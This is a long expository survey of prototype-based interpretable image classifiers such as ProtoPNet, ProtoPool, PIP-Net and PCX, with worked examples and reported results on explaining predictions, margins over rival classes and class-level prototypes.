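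Unchanged predictions are a real advantage, but they don't show that the prototypes are the right ones. Take the made-up Blue Grosbeak photograph again, with its body and wing maps. Suppose that U replaces "body" with the sum of the two maps and leaves "wing" alone:

| | Original maps | Recombined maps |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the photograph | body 1, wing 1 | sum 2, wing 1 |
| Weights for Blue Grosbeak | 5, 3 | 5, −2 |
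| Weights for Grandala | 6, 0 | 6, −6 |
| Logits | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 |

Both versions compute the same logits, although the wing map adds 3 to the logit for Blue Grosbeak in one and subtracts 2 in the other. Infinitely many other matrices would also preserve the logits. EPIC uses purity to select one, which is a sensible criterion, but this is a choice about how to describe the network that the network's computation doesn't determine.

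EPIC's standard explanation is within-class because it ranks the feature maps by how much each adds to the logit of the predicted class. But the rewritten linear layer has weights for every class, so subtracting the rival class's weights from the predicted class's weights before ranking would give a between-class explanation with almost no extra computation.

Some networks already contain prototypes, but these may be useless as explanations. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, including 129 from 2025, up from 42 in 2023. They examined 101 in detail, and only 26 of these offer explicit explanations by parts or cases. Many of the rest use prototypes to cope with scarce labels or with differences between hospitals. Some discard the prototypes after training, so the prototypes cannot be part of the reason for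 a prediction.

### One class's prototypes, or everyone's

In ProtoPNet, every prototype belongs to one class. This makes the support for a class easy to read, because a list of the crow prototypes with their activations gives nearly all the evidence for "crow". The drawback is duplication, since many species have similar parts but each species has its own prototypes. With ten prototypes per species, 200 species need 2,000.

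*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which classes share a pool of prototypes. Each class has up to ten slots, and each slot assigns a probability to every prototype in the pool. These probabilities are equal at the start of training, but by the end nearly all the probability is on one prototype. Another loss term stops a class from filling two slots with the same prototype. ProtoPool also scores a prototype's match to an image as its highest similarity minus its average similarity across the image, so a prototype of plain sky, which matches half the photograph, scores low.

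ProtoPool classified 80.3% of bird photographs correctly with 202 prototypes and a ResNet-34 encoder. ProtoPNet and TesNet, in which each prototype belongs to one class, reached 79.5% with 1,655 prototypes and 82.7% with 2,000, respectively. Sharing prototypes between classes lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points compared with TesNet, but reduced the number of prototypes by about nine tenths.

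Sharing prototypes makes between-class explanations much easier. Rymarczyk and colleagues show two yellow birds, the Prothonotary Warbler and the Wilson Warbler, that share four prototypes of yellow feathers and each have three of their own for the head and wings. If the shared prototypes have equal weights for both species, they add the same amount to both logits and cancel in the margin, so the explanation meets Lipton's condition automatically. In a ProtoPNet, each warbler might have its own yellow-feather prototype, and the reader would have to compare the two, as with the beaks of the crow and the magpie.

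Sharing can go wrong if a prototype stands for two different things. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cartoon children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained to make all happy pictures resemble the same prototypes may learn one prototype for both, since the class label does not distinguish a sun from a dog. Clst has this weakness. PIP-Net reduces it by learning prototypes before it learns classes. It takes two versions of each image, altered in ways a person would consider unimportant, and trains the encoder to assign matching patches to the same prototype. An additional term keeps every prototype in use, because otherwise the network could meet this objective by assigning every patch to the same prototype.

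PIP-Net then connects prototypes to classes with weights that are never negative and mostly zero. Its explanations work like a scoring sheet, on which each part found in the image adds points to the classes that have it. An image with none of the known parts scores low for every class, so the network can leave it unclassified. But no part can lower a class's score. If a crow photograph lacks the magpie's white patch, the magpie class gets no points for the patch, and the patch won't appear in an explanation that lists only the parts found.

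ProtoTree, which predates ProtoPool, handles absence more directly. It arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree, where an image goes one way at each fork if it contains the prototypical part and the other way if it doesn't. The path the image takes is the explanation. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that such a path may consist only of absences, so that the tree predicts "sparrow" because the bird has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, which is true of many other species. Such a path is a poor within-class explanation, but it can be just what the user needs to tell two species apart, because the fork where their paths diverge shows a feature that one has and the other lacks. However, training determines the forks, and an early fork may separate two similar species by a trivial feature.

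Prototypes that each belong to one class are probably the simpler choice for an auditor who mostly asks whether a model has good reasons for its predictions. Prototypes shared between classes seem better for users who keep confusing similar classes, provided someone has checked that each prototype represents a single concept.

### Typical cases and borderline cases

Prototypes can sit in the middle of a class or near its edge. Bien and Tibshirani noted that older methods for shrinking a training set tend to keep examples on the boundary between classes, because those matter most for accuracy. Their own method instead keeps examples from regions where one class dominates. ProtoPNet also learns central prototypes, because its Clst and Sep loss terms push them away from the boundary.

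Wang, Liu and colleagues argued in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) that a network should have both central prototypes, which they call "trivial", and "support" prototypes near the boundary between classes. They took the idea from the support vector machine, an older classifier that relies on the training examples closest to the boundary. Their network, ST-ProtoPNet, learns each kind in a separate branch on top of a shared encoder and adds up the two branches' logits.

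The branches differ in one loss term. For every pair of classes, the central branch's term pushes apart the two most similar prototypes, one from each class, while the boundary branch's term pulls together the two least similar. Both branches keep the cluster and separation terms, so the boundary prototypes still have to represent their own class.

Adding up the logits of two branches usually helps by itself, so the fair comparison is with networks that have two branches of the same kind. These are the accuracies on cropped photographs of 200 bird species, in per cent:

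| Prototypes | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 77.6 | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| Two central branches | 81.8 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| Two boundary branches | 82.4 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| One of each (ST-ProtoPNet) | 83.2 | 83.5 | 86.1 |

The mixture scores highest every time, 0.5 to 0.8 points above two boundary branches. The much larger gap of about 4 points between the original ProtoPNet and two central branches comes from the extra branch and other changes, not from the boundary. These changes include a different similarity measure and a term that makes the prototypes of a class differ from one another.

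Central and boundary prototypes also differ in what they show. For the Laysan Albatross and the Sooty Albatross, some central prototypes showed the surface of the sea, which is easy to learn because albatrosses are so often photographed over it. The boundary prototypes showed only parts of the birds, such as heads and bellies. On uncropped photographs, the regions that boundary prototypes marked overlapped somewhat better with the bird's outline, at 42.0% against 37.7% for central ones. The share of activation that fell on the bird was nearly the same, at 63.9% and 63.1%, so the albatross example may exaggerate the difference. If the network does use the sea, a sea prototype is still a valid explanation, and it shows the user a fault in the network that the boundary branch partly corrects by learning something else.

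Boundary prototypes should help with between-class questions, because similar parts are easier to compare. A user can learn more from two heads that differ in one stripe than from a head and a stretch of water. On average, Wang and colleagues' boundary prototypes from different species were closer together than the image patches they matched (a cosine distance of 0.73 against 0.93), while central prototypes were farther apart than their patches (1.00 against 0.92). But the term that pulls prototypes together covers all 19,900 pairs of species and treats an albatross and a hummingbird the same as two albatrosses. A boundary prototype therefore may not be near the boundary with the species the user wants to compare.

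## Reading one prediction: support for its class and margin over a rival

Most prototype networks end with a weighted sum, so calculating each prototype's contribution to a prediction takes only multiplication and addition. Within-class and between-class explanations use the same activations but different weights.

### Support and margin

Write aⱼ for the activation of prototype j, and w(j, c) for the weight between that prototype and class c. The logit of class c is

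logit(c) = Σⱼ aⱼ × w(j, c)

Each term in this sum is one prototype's support for the class. Subtracting the logit of a rival class r gives the margin:

margin(c, r) = Σⱼ aⱼ × [w(j, c) − w(j, r)]

Some networks, though not ProtoPNet, also add a constant to each logit, so the margin includes the difference between the two classes' constants.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker activated a head prototype of that species at 6.499 and a wing prototype at 4.392. If both prototypes have a weight of 1 for this species, together they add about 10.9 to its logit. If a rival species also had a weight of 1 for the wing prototype, the wing would still add 4.392 to the woodpecker's support but nothing to its margin over that rival.

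Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give a made-up example with two classes, royal penguin and emperor penguin, and five prototypes. Multiplying out their numbers for one photograph gives this:

| Prototype | Activation | Weights (royal, emperor) | Support for royal | Support for emperor | Part of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
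| Emperor beak | 1 | 0, 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 0, 10 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 5, 7 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 10, 0 | 80 | 0 | +80 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 15, 0 | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| Total | | | 115 | 47 | 68 |

The network predicts "royal penguin" over "emperor penguin" by a margin of 68. The bird's black back and white belly support "royal penguin" by 5 when that class is considered alone, but they reduce its margin by 2 because they support "emperor penguin" slightly more.

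Activation alone is a poor guide to a prototype's importance. Soria and colleagues take an activation of 2 or less to mean that the part is absent, yet the crests add 30 to the margin, as much as the more strongly activated neck patch subtracts. A display that ranks prototypes by activation would put the crests third, and one limited to the top two would omit them.

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) considers this a defect of the networks themselves. In one of its examples, PIP-Net labels a photograph of a fish crow as a common raven. The most similar prototype, a patch of feathers, correctly supports the crow, but a less similar prototype, a hooked beak, outweighs it because its weight is larger. PIP-Net's weights have no upper limit and average 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so equally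 good matches can count for more in one species than in another.

Their objection is strongest against displays that show only similarity. If the display shows activation times weight, the reader can see that the beak determined the prediction and that the match was poor, which is useful to know when the prediction is wrong.

### Why "it has a royal beak" is not enough

ProtoPNet usually shows the user a fixed number of the most activated prototypes. If it showed only one for the penguin photograph, the explanation would be that the photograph contains a royal beak, with an activation of 8. The user could also infer that no other prototype has an activation above 8.

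Soria and colleagues point out that another image could fit this description and get the other label. If the activations were 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, the royal beak would still be the best match at 8, but the logits would be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The royal beak supports "royal penguin" in both images, but it decides the prediction only in the first, because the second also clearly shows the emperor's beak and neck patch.

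Stating the two highest activations is enough to guarantee the prediction. Suppose we know that the royal beak has an activation of 8, that the emperor's neck patch has 3, and that no other activation exceeds 3. The worst case for "royal penguin" occurs when the emperor beak and the black back and white belly both reach 3 while the crests are at 0. The logits would then be 95 for royal and 81 for emperor, so the classifier would still predict royal, by a margin of 14.

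The second fact in this explanation is evidence for the emperor penguin. It lowers the margin by 30, but it is included because it limits how high every match the explanation doesn't state can be. A user who reads "royal penguin, because of the royal beak and the emperor's neck patch" will reasonably be confused. It would be clearer to say that the royal beak matches at 8 and nothing else matches above 3. In this example that wording is also more general, because any image with a royal beak match of at least 8 and all other matches at 3 or below has a margin of at least 14.

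### Adding facts until no rival can win

An abductive explanation is a condition that an input meets and that guarantees the same prediction for every other input that meets it. In earlier work, the condition was usually that a set of pixels keep their values, whatever the other pixels show. Proving this guarantee for a large network is very slow, and a list of pixels means little to most people. Soria and colleagues instead define the condition in the latent space, using facts such as how strongly a prototype matches, and call the result an abductive latent explanation.

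Their simplest procedure works like this:

1. State the highest activation. Every unstated activation must then lie between 0 and the lowest stated one.
2. Construct the worst case for each rival class. Unstated prototypes with a larger weight for the rival than for the predicted class get the highest value they could have, and the rest get the lowest.
3. Exclude each rival that doesn't overtake the predicted class even in its worst case.
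4. If any rivals remain, state the next-highest activation and check them again.

Because the margin is a weighted sum, the procedure can find the worst case for the predicted class by setting each unstated activation separately to its least favorable value within the stated limits. This makes the check quick, and it doesn't require an automated theorem prover. Perhaps no real image could produce that combination of activations. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be longer than it would be if the procedure considered only possible images.

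Two other versions use geometry to narrow the limits. The first uses the triangle inequality. If an image patch is 0.2 away from a crow-beak prototype, and that prototype is 1.0 away from a magpie-beak prototype, the patch must be between 0.8 and 1.2 away from the magpie beak. ProtoPNet's formula then puts its similarity to the magpie beak between about 0.53 and 0.94, even though that similarity was never stated. The second version treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. The patch must lie where the spheres intersect, and the procedure encloses that region in a smaller sphere. Both versions end by testing whether each stated fact can be removed, and keep only those the guarantee needs.

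### How long the explanations get

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. These are the average numbers of activations that the simplest procedure had to state:

| Images | Prototypes at the start | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
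| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten varied classes) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

For birds, explanations averaged 239.3 prototypes over all predictions, about 24 times the ten that ProtoPNet usually displays. The averages don't quite support Soria and colleagues' inference that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for these models. Correctly labelled cars averaged 12.3 prototypes, so many of them may have needed ten or fewer. The inference is much safer for birds and flowers, though a few very long explanations can raise those averages too.

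Each fact in a geometric explanation concerns the similarity of one prototype to one patch. With 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes, a bird photograph has 98,000 such pairs. Explanations built with the triangle inequality needed an average of 671 pairs for correct predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones. To compare this count fairly with the 217 activations, Soria and colleagues multiply the activations by 49, because each one also implies that the prototype matches the other patches no better. On that basis, the geometric explanations of correct predictions are much shorter, but 671 facts are still too many for a person to read.

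In every collection with wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. Soria and colleagues suggest using length as a sign that the model is uncertain. That may work, but I-don't-know cases often have small margins, and when the margin is small, an explanation must include more activations to rule out a rival class. Length may therefore add little to the margin, which takes a single subtraction to compute.

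### Do other networks need fewer facts?

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. One of these, a Gaussian version of ProtoPNet, represents each prototype as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a point. Stating activations from the highest down, as before, took these average numbers:

| Network | CUB-200 | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets |
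|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained | not trained |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

The TesNet figure for pets assumes ten prototypes per breed, of which it needed 4.4%.

PIP-Net's result on birds stands out, plausibly because its weights are never negative and are mostly zero, so an unstated prototype can help only a few rivals. Its activations also cannot exceed 1. In ProtoPNet, nearly every prototype has a small effect on nearly every class, so hundreds of weak unstated matches could together change the result. Soria and colleagues conclude that networks like PIP-Net are inherently better suited to formal guarantees.

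The other columns make this less convincing. On pets, PIP-Net needed more activations than ProtoPNet. A different procedure, designed for PIP-Net's sparse weights, reduced its average on pets from 131 to 30, but on birds it needed more than 200 instead of 18, or about 28% of the prototypes. Explanation length depends heavily on the procedure as well as the network.

That procedure explains the support for the predicted class separately from its margin over a rival. It first states the activation of every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact logit and a complete within-class explanation. It then assumes that every unstated prototype has an activation of 1, finds the rival that would score highest, and states whichever activation lowers that rival's score most. Suppose the magpie class has a weight of 12 for a white patch, and the patch has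 an activation of 0.1 in a crow photograph. Stating this activation lowers the magpie's highest possible logit by (1 − 0.1) × 12 = 10.8. The second part of the explanation therefore lists mostly features that a rival would need and the image lacks.

The comparison also needs care because Soria and colleagues did not remove redundant prototypes before measuring, as people often do in practice, and the networks differ in how many prototypes and patches they have. They prefer to compare the share of prototypes needed, but a user has to read the actual number. ProtoPool needed a larger share of its prototypes on birds (30.5%) than ProtoPNet did, but its 67 facts are easier to read than ProtoPNet's 314. The counts also vary widely around their averages. PIP-Net's average of 18 has a standard deviation of 38, so most images probably need fewer than 18 and a few need many more. The geometric versions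 for TesNet and the Gaussian network ran out of time on birds.

Even ProtoPNet's figure for birds is 239 in one paper and 314 in the other, although both models were about 84% accurate. Differences of that size between networks may come from how they were trained.

### What the lengths mean for interpretability

Soria and colleagues argue that the length of these explanations reflects a property of prototype networks rather than a fault in their method, and that it limits the claim that such networks are interpretable. They are right that ten pictures are usually not enough to determine a prediction. People may well read "this is a crow because of these ten parts" as a sufficient reason, but it isn't one for most of the models tested.

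A guarantee must hold for every input that meets its condition, but users usually ask about one photograph. For one photograph, a short explanation can be exact if it includes the total of the contributions it doesn't list individually. In the penguin prediction, the royal beak contributes +80 and everything else contributes −12, giving a margin of 68. Splitting the −12 into +30 and −42 is better still, because a small total can hide large contributions that cancel out.

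This would show whether the displayed pictures account for most of the margin, though a user could still wrongly expect the same label for the next bird with a royal beak. If a ProtoPNet's ten most important prototypes contribute 5 to a margin of 6, they are a decent summary. If the remaining 1,990 contribute most of the margin, no selection of ten will explain the prediction well, and the user should know that.

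### Evidence against a class

The penguin network has no negative weights, so a prototype can count against a class only by supporting its rival. ProtoPNet starts with negative weights, but Chen and colleagues later push them towards zero to discourage reasoning by elimination.

They give up less than it seems. Let S(c) be the sum of the activations of class c's own prototypes, and T the sum over all prototypes. With ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5,

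logit(c) = S(c) − 0.5 × [T − S(c)] = 1.5 × S(c) − 0.5 × T

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in every margin. If the crow prototypes sum to 10 and the magpie prototypes to 6, the margin is 6 with the negative weights and 4 without them. Equal negative weights enlarge the margins but don't change the ranking of the classes, and only unequal ones can change which class wins. Equal negative weights also make the explanation harder to read, because a matching sparrow prototype would appear as evidence against "crow" even though it counts just as much against "magpie".

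*Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) briefly describes NP-ProtoPNet, a variant that holds the last layer fixed and keeps negative reasoning to improve accuracy.

Saralajew and colleagues observe that "negative reasoning" has two meanings. In ProtoPNet, it means that the presence of a part lowers a class's score, as a white wing patch might for "crow". In classification-by-components, a method from 2019, it means that the absence of a part raises a class's score, so a bird with no white patch is more likely to be a crow.

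Saralajew and colleagues' revised version of classification-by-components gives each class two numbers for every component, which is their word for a shared prototype. The importance b says how much the component matters to the class, and a class's importances add up to 1. The requirement r is 1 if the component should be present and 0 if it should be absent, or something in between. If d is the component's activation, from 0 to 1, the class's score is

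score = Σ b × [r × d + (1 − r) × (1 − d)]

Suppose that crows and magpies both require a black beak, that magpies require a white patch and crows require its absence, and that every importance is 0.5. A photograph activates the beak at 0.9 and the patch at 0.1:

| Component | Support for crow | Support for magpie | Part of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black beak, detected at 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
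| White patch, detected at 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The beak and the missing white patch support "crow" equally, but the missing patch provides the whole margin over the rival class. Expanding the formula turns evidence from absence into a constant plus a negative weight, so the calculation is close to an ordinary linear layer. It is easier to read because the constant appears next to the part it belongs to, as credit for the missing patch, and because the limits on b and r keep the scores between 0 and 1.

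The 2019 version lacked one of those limits. It divided each class's evidence by the total importance of that class's components, so a class could score 1 from components that hardly mattered to it. Using importances that add up to 1 fixes this.

In one of Saralajew and colleagues' examples, the network labels a vermilion flycatcher partly because the bird has a pointed beak and lacks the broad beak of a cardinal, another red bird. Their network classified 87.8% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.3% for PIP-Net with the same type of encoder. They attribute this gain to negative reasoning, which uses the absence of parts as evidence. When they allowed the network to use only parts that were present, its accuracy fell to 28.6%.

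The fall to 28.6% exaggerates how much absence matters, because PIP-Net also uses only parts that are present and reaches 84.3%. The fall seems to come from using only present parts while also requiring the weights to add up to 1. The 3.5-point difference from PIP-Net is a better estimate of the benefit, although the two networks also differ in their training loss.

A part's absence can be misleading evidence, because the network can fail to detect a part that is there. If a branch hides the magpie's wing, the white patch has a low activation, which counts as support for "crow". In the example above, an image in which the network detects nothing would score 0.5 for crow and 0 for magpie. An explanation that cites a missing part should therefore show where the part would have been, so the user can check whether it was visible. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that interpreting the components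 of their network takes expert knowledge, and they call the network only partially interpretable because users can't see why the encoder treats two patches as similar.

In *ProtoArgNet*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) show evidence for and against a class on the image itself. Their model finds where each shared prototype best matches the image, then uses a small neural network to combine these matches into one map per class, which they call a super-prototype. Positive cells support the class, negative cells "attack" it, and the sum of all cells is the class's score. For a photograph of a Baird's sparrow whose tail they had coloured black, the map for that species was positive at the head and negative at the tail. The explanation paired the head with a training image of a Baird's sparrow and the tail with one of a rusty blackbird.

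Ayoobi and colleagues report that ProtoArgNet reached 85.4% accuracy on birds, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. On SHAPES, where the arrangement of the parts determines the class, ProtoArgNet reached 99.8%, while the eight other prototype networks stayed near 50%. The small network in the middle makes this possible, but because of it, a prototype's contribution is no longer just its activation times a weight. To simplify that part for users, they merge maps that behave alike and draw the result as a graph of supporting and attacking arguments.

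Evidence against one class does not necessarily favour another. The black tail counts against "Baird's sparrow", but it may count just as much against every other brown sparrow. Each class's score is the sum of its map, so subtracting the rival's map from the class's own, cell by cell, would show which locations favour each species.

### When the nearest prototype decides

Learning vector quantization, an older family of methods, gives each class one or more prototypes and assigns an input to the class of the nearest one, without a weighted sum. A sufficient explanation therefore needs only one fact, such as "the nearest prototype is a crow", while one for a ProtoPNet might need hundreds.

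The usual measure of how clearly the class won is the relative distance. If the nearest prototype of the predicted class is at distance d₁ and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance d₂, it is

(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

If the own distance is 2 and the rival distance is 3, the measure is 1/5, or 0.2. Distances of 20 and 30 also give 0.2, while 20 and 21 give only 0.02, because the measure depends on the ratio of the distances, not their scale. A value of 0 means the input is equally far from both classes. Many implementations use squared distances, so 2 and 3 become 4 and 9 and the result rises to 0.38. Anyone reporting this number should therefore state whether the distances are squared.

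Sato and Yamada introduced the measure for training in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, with the opposite sign and with d₁ measured to the correct class. They also found it useful for identifying doubtful cases. In a test, their classifier recognized 99.95% of 6,500 printed Chinese characters. Rejecting characters within 0.02 of the boundary would have removed 0.08% of them, about five, and left no errors. They reported this threshold along with the test results, so it might not separate out the errors as well in a new set of characters.

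For a between-class explanation, the two prototypes used to compute the number are more informative than the number itself. Users can compare the input with its nearest crow and its nearest magpie when all three are shown together. For a particular rival, one can measure d₂ to that rival's nearest prototype. The drawback is lower accuracy. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, with distances measured between pixels, this method reached 80.5% with two prototypes per digit, while a weighted sum of similarities to 20 learned centres reached 92.2%.

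## Showing what the members of a class share and where they differ

Contributions and margins explain one prediction at a time. Finding out how a classifier recognizes crows in general requires combining the explanations of many crow photographs. The obvious method, averaging, mixes evidence found in nearly every photograph with evidence found in only a few.

### What an average hides

Suppose that a network labels ten photographs "crow", and that two of them show a telephone wire. The percentages in this made-up example are shares of the crow logit:

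| Evidence | Eight photographs without a wire | Two with a wire | Average | Photographs where it contributes | Photographs where it contributes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 50% | 20% | 44% | 10 | 8 |
| Black feathers | 40% | 20% | 36% | 10 | 0 |
| Feet | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Telephone wire | 0% | 50% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The feet and the wire have the same average contribution, although the feet are minor evidence for every crow and the wire is the main evidence for two of them. Counting the photographs in which each one contributes shows this difference. For a ProtoPNet, this means counting how often each prototype's contribution exceeds a chosen threshold.

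*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the count in the last column, which it calls prevalence. Prevalence would reveal the wire, but it would give the black feathers a score of zero, although they are the second-largest source of evidence. It's safer to report both how often a feature contributes and how much it contributes when it does. Neither number shows whether the feature separates crows from ravens, which are black too.

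Looking through saliency maps one by one is not a reliable substitute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that many maps can look fine because those images lack the misleading feature. If a fifth of all crow photographs show a wire, five random ones will all lack it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If only 2% show one, twenty random photographs will all lack it about two-thirds of the time.

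That study instead clusters the saliency maps of a class, and tests this on handwritten zeros, half of which are red. But a saliency map marks locations in an image, so maps that highlight the same wire at different heights may end up in different clusters.

### Grouping predictions by their reasons

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, group predictions by the features the network used, wherever those features were in the image. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), works on an existing network without retraining it:

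1. Choose a layer and treat each of its feature maps as a concept, such as "red colour" or "water". The training images in which a concept mattered most show what it means.
2. For each training image of a class, calculate how much each concept contributed to that class's logit. PCX normally does this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the logit. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each one added. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs added 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.
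3. Add up each concept's relevance over all positions in the image, then divide by the sum of the absolute values for all concepts. The result is a list of percentages, called the concept relevance vector.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors of the class. This describes them as several bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre μ, a spread and a share of the class. The centres are the prototypes.
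5. For a new prediction with vector ν, find the most likely cloud and calculate ν − μ. Positive entries are concepts that the network over-used compared with the prototype, and negative entries are concepts that it under-used.

A prototype in PCX represents a typical way the classifier reaches a prediction. PCX shows the user the training image whose vector is closest to the prototype's centre.

In one example, a network labels a photograph "flamingo" but relies more on water and less on red colour than usual. The prediction best fits a prototype for flamingos standing in water, and its likelihood is only slightly below normal. A saliency map would not have shown the lack of red.

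The likelihood also depends on how much each concept varies within the group. A deviation of ten percentage points is normal for a concept that varies widely but suspicious for one that hardly varies. Unusual combinations of concepts also lower the likelihood, even if each concept is within its normal range.

PCX clusters relevance scores rather than activations because activations also include features that are present but don't affect the prediction. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two by pooling eight classes from one animal family, such as snakes, and checking how often new images were assigned to the correct one of eight prototypes. Accuracy for the three networks tested was 56%, 67% and 71% with relevance scores, compared with 25%, 42% and 36% with average activations. Guessing would give 12.5%.

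This comparison may favor relevance scores. Relevance for "lion" starts from the lion logit and relevance for "tiger" from the tiger logit, which could help separate the two. Relevance for subgroups of a single class always starts from the same logit, so the starting point can't help separate them.

### One, two or four space shuttles

The user chooses how many prototypes PCX finds. Dreyer and colleagues show the effect of this number with ImageNet's "space shuttle" class. With one prototype, the nearest images show shuttles in all sorts of positions. With two and then four, the groups become more distinct, and separate prototypes appear for shuttles launching with a tail of fire, standing in exhibitions and landing.

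The single prototype fairly summarizes what the network relies on for the whole class. The four prototypes show that fire and dust clouds are typical only of launches. An auditor might then ask whether the network would call any launching rocket a space shuttle. To answer that, they would need the concept percentages for the launch prototype, since the pictures alone don't show whether the network uses the fire or the shuttle in front of it.

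The "fireboat" class is an even clearer case of a misleading average. Its single prototype shows boats spraying a little water, but using more prototypes reveals that some boats have strong fountains and others have none.

Using more prototypes also made them less stable when Dreyer and colleagues fitted the model to different parts of the data. But each prototype depended on fewer concepts, and the model assigned images to groups more accurately. Extra prototypes barely improved results on a test that removes concepts in the order given by the nearest prototype, except when the test removed only the top 10%.

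Some of the instability comes from having too little data. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps, so describing the spread of one cloud takes 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 numbers. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, or roughly 160 for each of eight prototypes. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images, and they leave choosing the number of prototypes automatically to future work.

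A reasonable procedure is to add prototypes until they no longer introduce new concepts, then refit the model on random halves of the images and keep the groups that reappear. The display should show the share of the class that each prototype represents, because four pictures of equal size suggest four groups of equal size.

Heydari, Said and colleagues used PCX on a network that finds cars in drone images of floods (*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, 2026). Four prototypes corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixture of blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11% of the training samples, and its vector had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average for all cars, where −1 means exactly opposite.

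An average can hide even a group as extreme as this. Suppose the blurry cars, 11% of the class, all had the vector −v and the other cars all had v. The average would be 0.89v − 0.11v = 0.78v, whose components are in the same proportions as those of v, so it would not reveal that some cars had the opposite vector.

### Outliers, and outliers that look normal

A prediction with a low likelihood under every prototype of its class is an outlier. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether low likelihood could identify images from unrelated collections, such as indoor scenes and textures. A score of 100 in this table means the method ranked every foreign image as more unusual than every ordinary one, and 50 is no better than chance. Energy is an established method that combines all the logits into one number.

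| Networks trained on | PCX | Energy | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 98.0 | 87.4 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet | 99.1 | 99.6 | 95.9 |

PCX is clearly best on birds, and Energy is slightly better on the other two. These tests used only one prototype per class, so they provide no evidence that subgroups help. The foreign images were also easy to detect. PCX scored between 71 and 83 in a harder test, where the foreign images were of other species from the same animal family.

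PCX adds a reason to each warning. It flagged a correctly labelled ostrich because the network had relied heavily on the fence in front of the bird and too little on the shape of its head. In Heydari and colleagues' flood images, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX marked this as an outlier because the network had relied too heavily on a concept for the side windows of white vehicles.

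However, PCX measures what is normal for the network, which may rely on irrelevant features. For example, the network labeled a blurry image from an unrelated collection "Windsor tie", and PCX rated the image as normal. Many training images of ties have a low resolution, so the network had learned to use blur as evidence for ties.

The "carton" class has both kinds of problem. The most relevant concept for its single prototype is a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image, so the typical evidence is spurious. The outliers include a cluster of cats sitting in cartons, where the network uses the cat's features as evidence for "carton". The network also gives these images a high probability of being cartons, so a check for low confidence would miss them. With more prototypes, one of them represents the cats. Both the prototypes and the outliers are therefore worth inspecting before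 the prototypes are used to approve new predictions.

### Several prototypes for the same wing

Adding prototypes doesn't help if they all show the same thing. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of a ProtoPNet's four most activated prototypes mark overlapping regions near a bird's wing. The paper proposes two scores for this problem.

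The distinctiveness score is computed from boxes of fixed size, one around each prototype's best match in an image. Each pair of boxes has an overlap ratio, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The score is 1 minus the average of these ratios over all pairs and images. If three of four boxes coincide and the fourth doesn't overlap them, three of the six pairs have a ratio of 1 and the others have a ratio of 0, so the score is 0.5.

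Prototypes scattered over the background could also score well, so the comprehensiveness score measures how much of the object the prototypes cover. It is computed by merging the regions where each prototype's similarity is above a threshold and comparing the merged region with the outline of the object in the same way.

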